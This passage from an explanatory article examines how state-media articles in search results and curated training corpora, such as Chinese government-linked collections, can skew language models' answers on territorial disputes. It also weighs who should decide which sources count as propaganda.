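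The researchers varied two features of the search. The articles came either from outlets' English pages, which mainly address foreigners, or from their pages in other languages, which mainly address domestic readers. The system searched either only the media of the country associated with the question's language or the pooled media of every country that claimed the territory. A question about Crimea in Russian might therefore retrieve Russian outlets' English articles, their Russian articles, or a mixture of articles from Russian and Ukrainian outlets. This gave four combinations per model, or 16 in total.

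They measured three things:

- **Factual agreement:** how often the model's English answer named the same country as Wikipedia.
- **Consistency:** how often answers to the same question in two different languages named the same country.
- **Geopolitical bias:** how much more often the model agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory than in the languages of the other claimants.

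The formula for geopolitical bias is:

bias = (*C* − *N*) ÷ *N*

*C* is the rate at which the model agrees with Wikipedia in the controlling country's language, and *N* is the average rate in the other claimants' languages. If a model agrees with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% of the time in the others, the bias is 100%.

The table shows how retrieval changed factual agreement. The Wikipedia results come from the same kind of test, using Wikipedia articles instead of state media.

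| Source of retrieved articles | Settings tested | Agreement rose | Little change | Agreement fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| State media | 16 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The comparison favors Wikipedia because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia. The drop in half of the state media settings is more informative, but it is also measured against Wikipedia's answers, and some territorial disputes have no answer that both sides accept.

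English-language state media made answers diverge most. When the system searched only one country's English articles, the bias exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R. Li and colleagues suggest that the English articles may be more polarizing, and that models may also adopt a biased perspective more readily from English text. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Pooling the claimants' media made answers less biased and more consistent across languages for every model and source, but it also produced the lowest factual agreement with Wikipedia.

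A pool can also contain far more articles from one country than another. In a separate case study, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones. On most of the ten Crimea-related topics they identified, at least 95% of the extracted facts came from the Russian outlets. A search engine that ranks articles only by their similarity to the question would probably find mostly Russian accounts, even if it searched both countries' media.

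Developers need to treat search as a separate problem from training, even though newer models may handle conflicting sources better and an ordinary web search also finds independent news. OpenAI left web search out of its political bias evaluation because search involves separate systems that find and select sources. In search, developers can immediately block a domain or change its ranking, and they can show users where a claim came from. But a blocked domain's articles can still reach the system through reprints, as they can in training.

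### Officially curated corpora

In China, organizations close to the government also produce training text for developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus* records that a committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association released a first batch of basic Chinese corpora in December 2023. The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, which seems to belong to the same series, followed in September 2026.

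In *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, a post on a translation blog, Cowhig (2026) suggests that the curators may filter out ideologically suspect material. China's media rules make that a reasonable guess, but Cowhig doesn't document such a filter. Chinese corpora with similar names are also not necessarily the same product. *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* describes a collection from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) with 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages and 22 terabytes of English ones.

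Raw Chinese web data contains so much spam that a curated corpus could save every developer a lot of work. *AI-Ready Public Corpora* (2026), a Chinese study, describes public corpora as new infrastructure for economic and social development. Other governments could use the same argument to support languages that commercial developers neglect.

The political downside of a curated corpus depends on what the curators leave out. If they select only approved sources, removing duplicates or limiting their weight won't restore the missing accounts. A foreign company that used such a corpus to improve its model's Chinese could bring the same omissions into the model. Matching the corpus against known official articles would show how much official wording it contains, but to find out what is missing, developers would have to compare it with uncensored Chinese writing.

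Chinese developers have less freedom to correct such a selection. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, reports that developers there must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. These libraries aren't public but probably include the names of leaders and subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet. Services must also register with the internet regulator before launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025. A developer that added independent reporting on these subjects could make its model harder to release in China.

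### Who should decide what counts as propaganda

Developers need a definition of propaganda to block domains or choose the reference collection for a matching filter, but not to limit how many copies of a text they train on or to test a model in different languages.

One argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they already select their training text, so keeping official articles is also a choice. Hannah Waight, one of the *Nature* paper's lead researchers, tells Tang that AI doesn't learn from the internet "in some neutral way". A developer can also correct a mistake faster than a legislature can.

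The argument against excluding government outlets is that a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, would decide which governments' accounts billions of people get to read. They might exclude an adversary's outlets more readily than an ally's. *CVC*, which introduces a set of Chinese value rules for training models, argues that current methods of aligning models with human values have a Western cultural bias. Its rules raise a similar problem, since someone has to choose which values count as Chinese.

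Developers could instead use an outside list with published criteria, such as State Media Monitor's. But that list classifies outlets by their independence, and a government-controlled outlet can still publish accurate articles. Blocking every outlet on the list would remove independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Blocking only the controlled outlets would keep those broadcasters but remove Ukraine's news agency Ukrinform along with Russia's RT. It would also remove Al Jazeera and, under the 2025 labels, Voice of America. Li and colleagues use the labels for research and explicitly decline to judge whether the outlets are truthful.

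Governments could decide which news sources are suitable for AI, and elected ones would at least answer to voters. But that would give a government the same kind of power that China's regulator has over news websites. The government would also have an interest in how models describe its own record.

Brookings, an American think tank, argues that political bias can't be eliminated. It rejects both the demand to build conservative values into chatbots in the name of neutrality and the creation of rival chatbots marketed as less "woke". If no selection of training data can be neutral, outsiders need to know what developers selected. According to Princeton SPIA, the *Nature* researchers call for companies to be more open about their training data. A company could begin by publishing its list of excluded domains and the amount of text it removed in each language. Speakers of those languages could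 then challenge its choices. This would reveal less to competitors than releasing the whole corpus, but it would show propagandists which domains to avoid.
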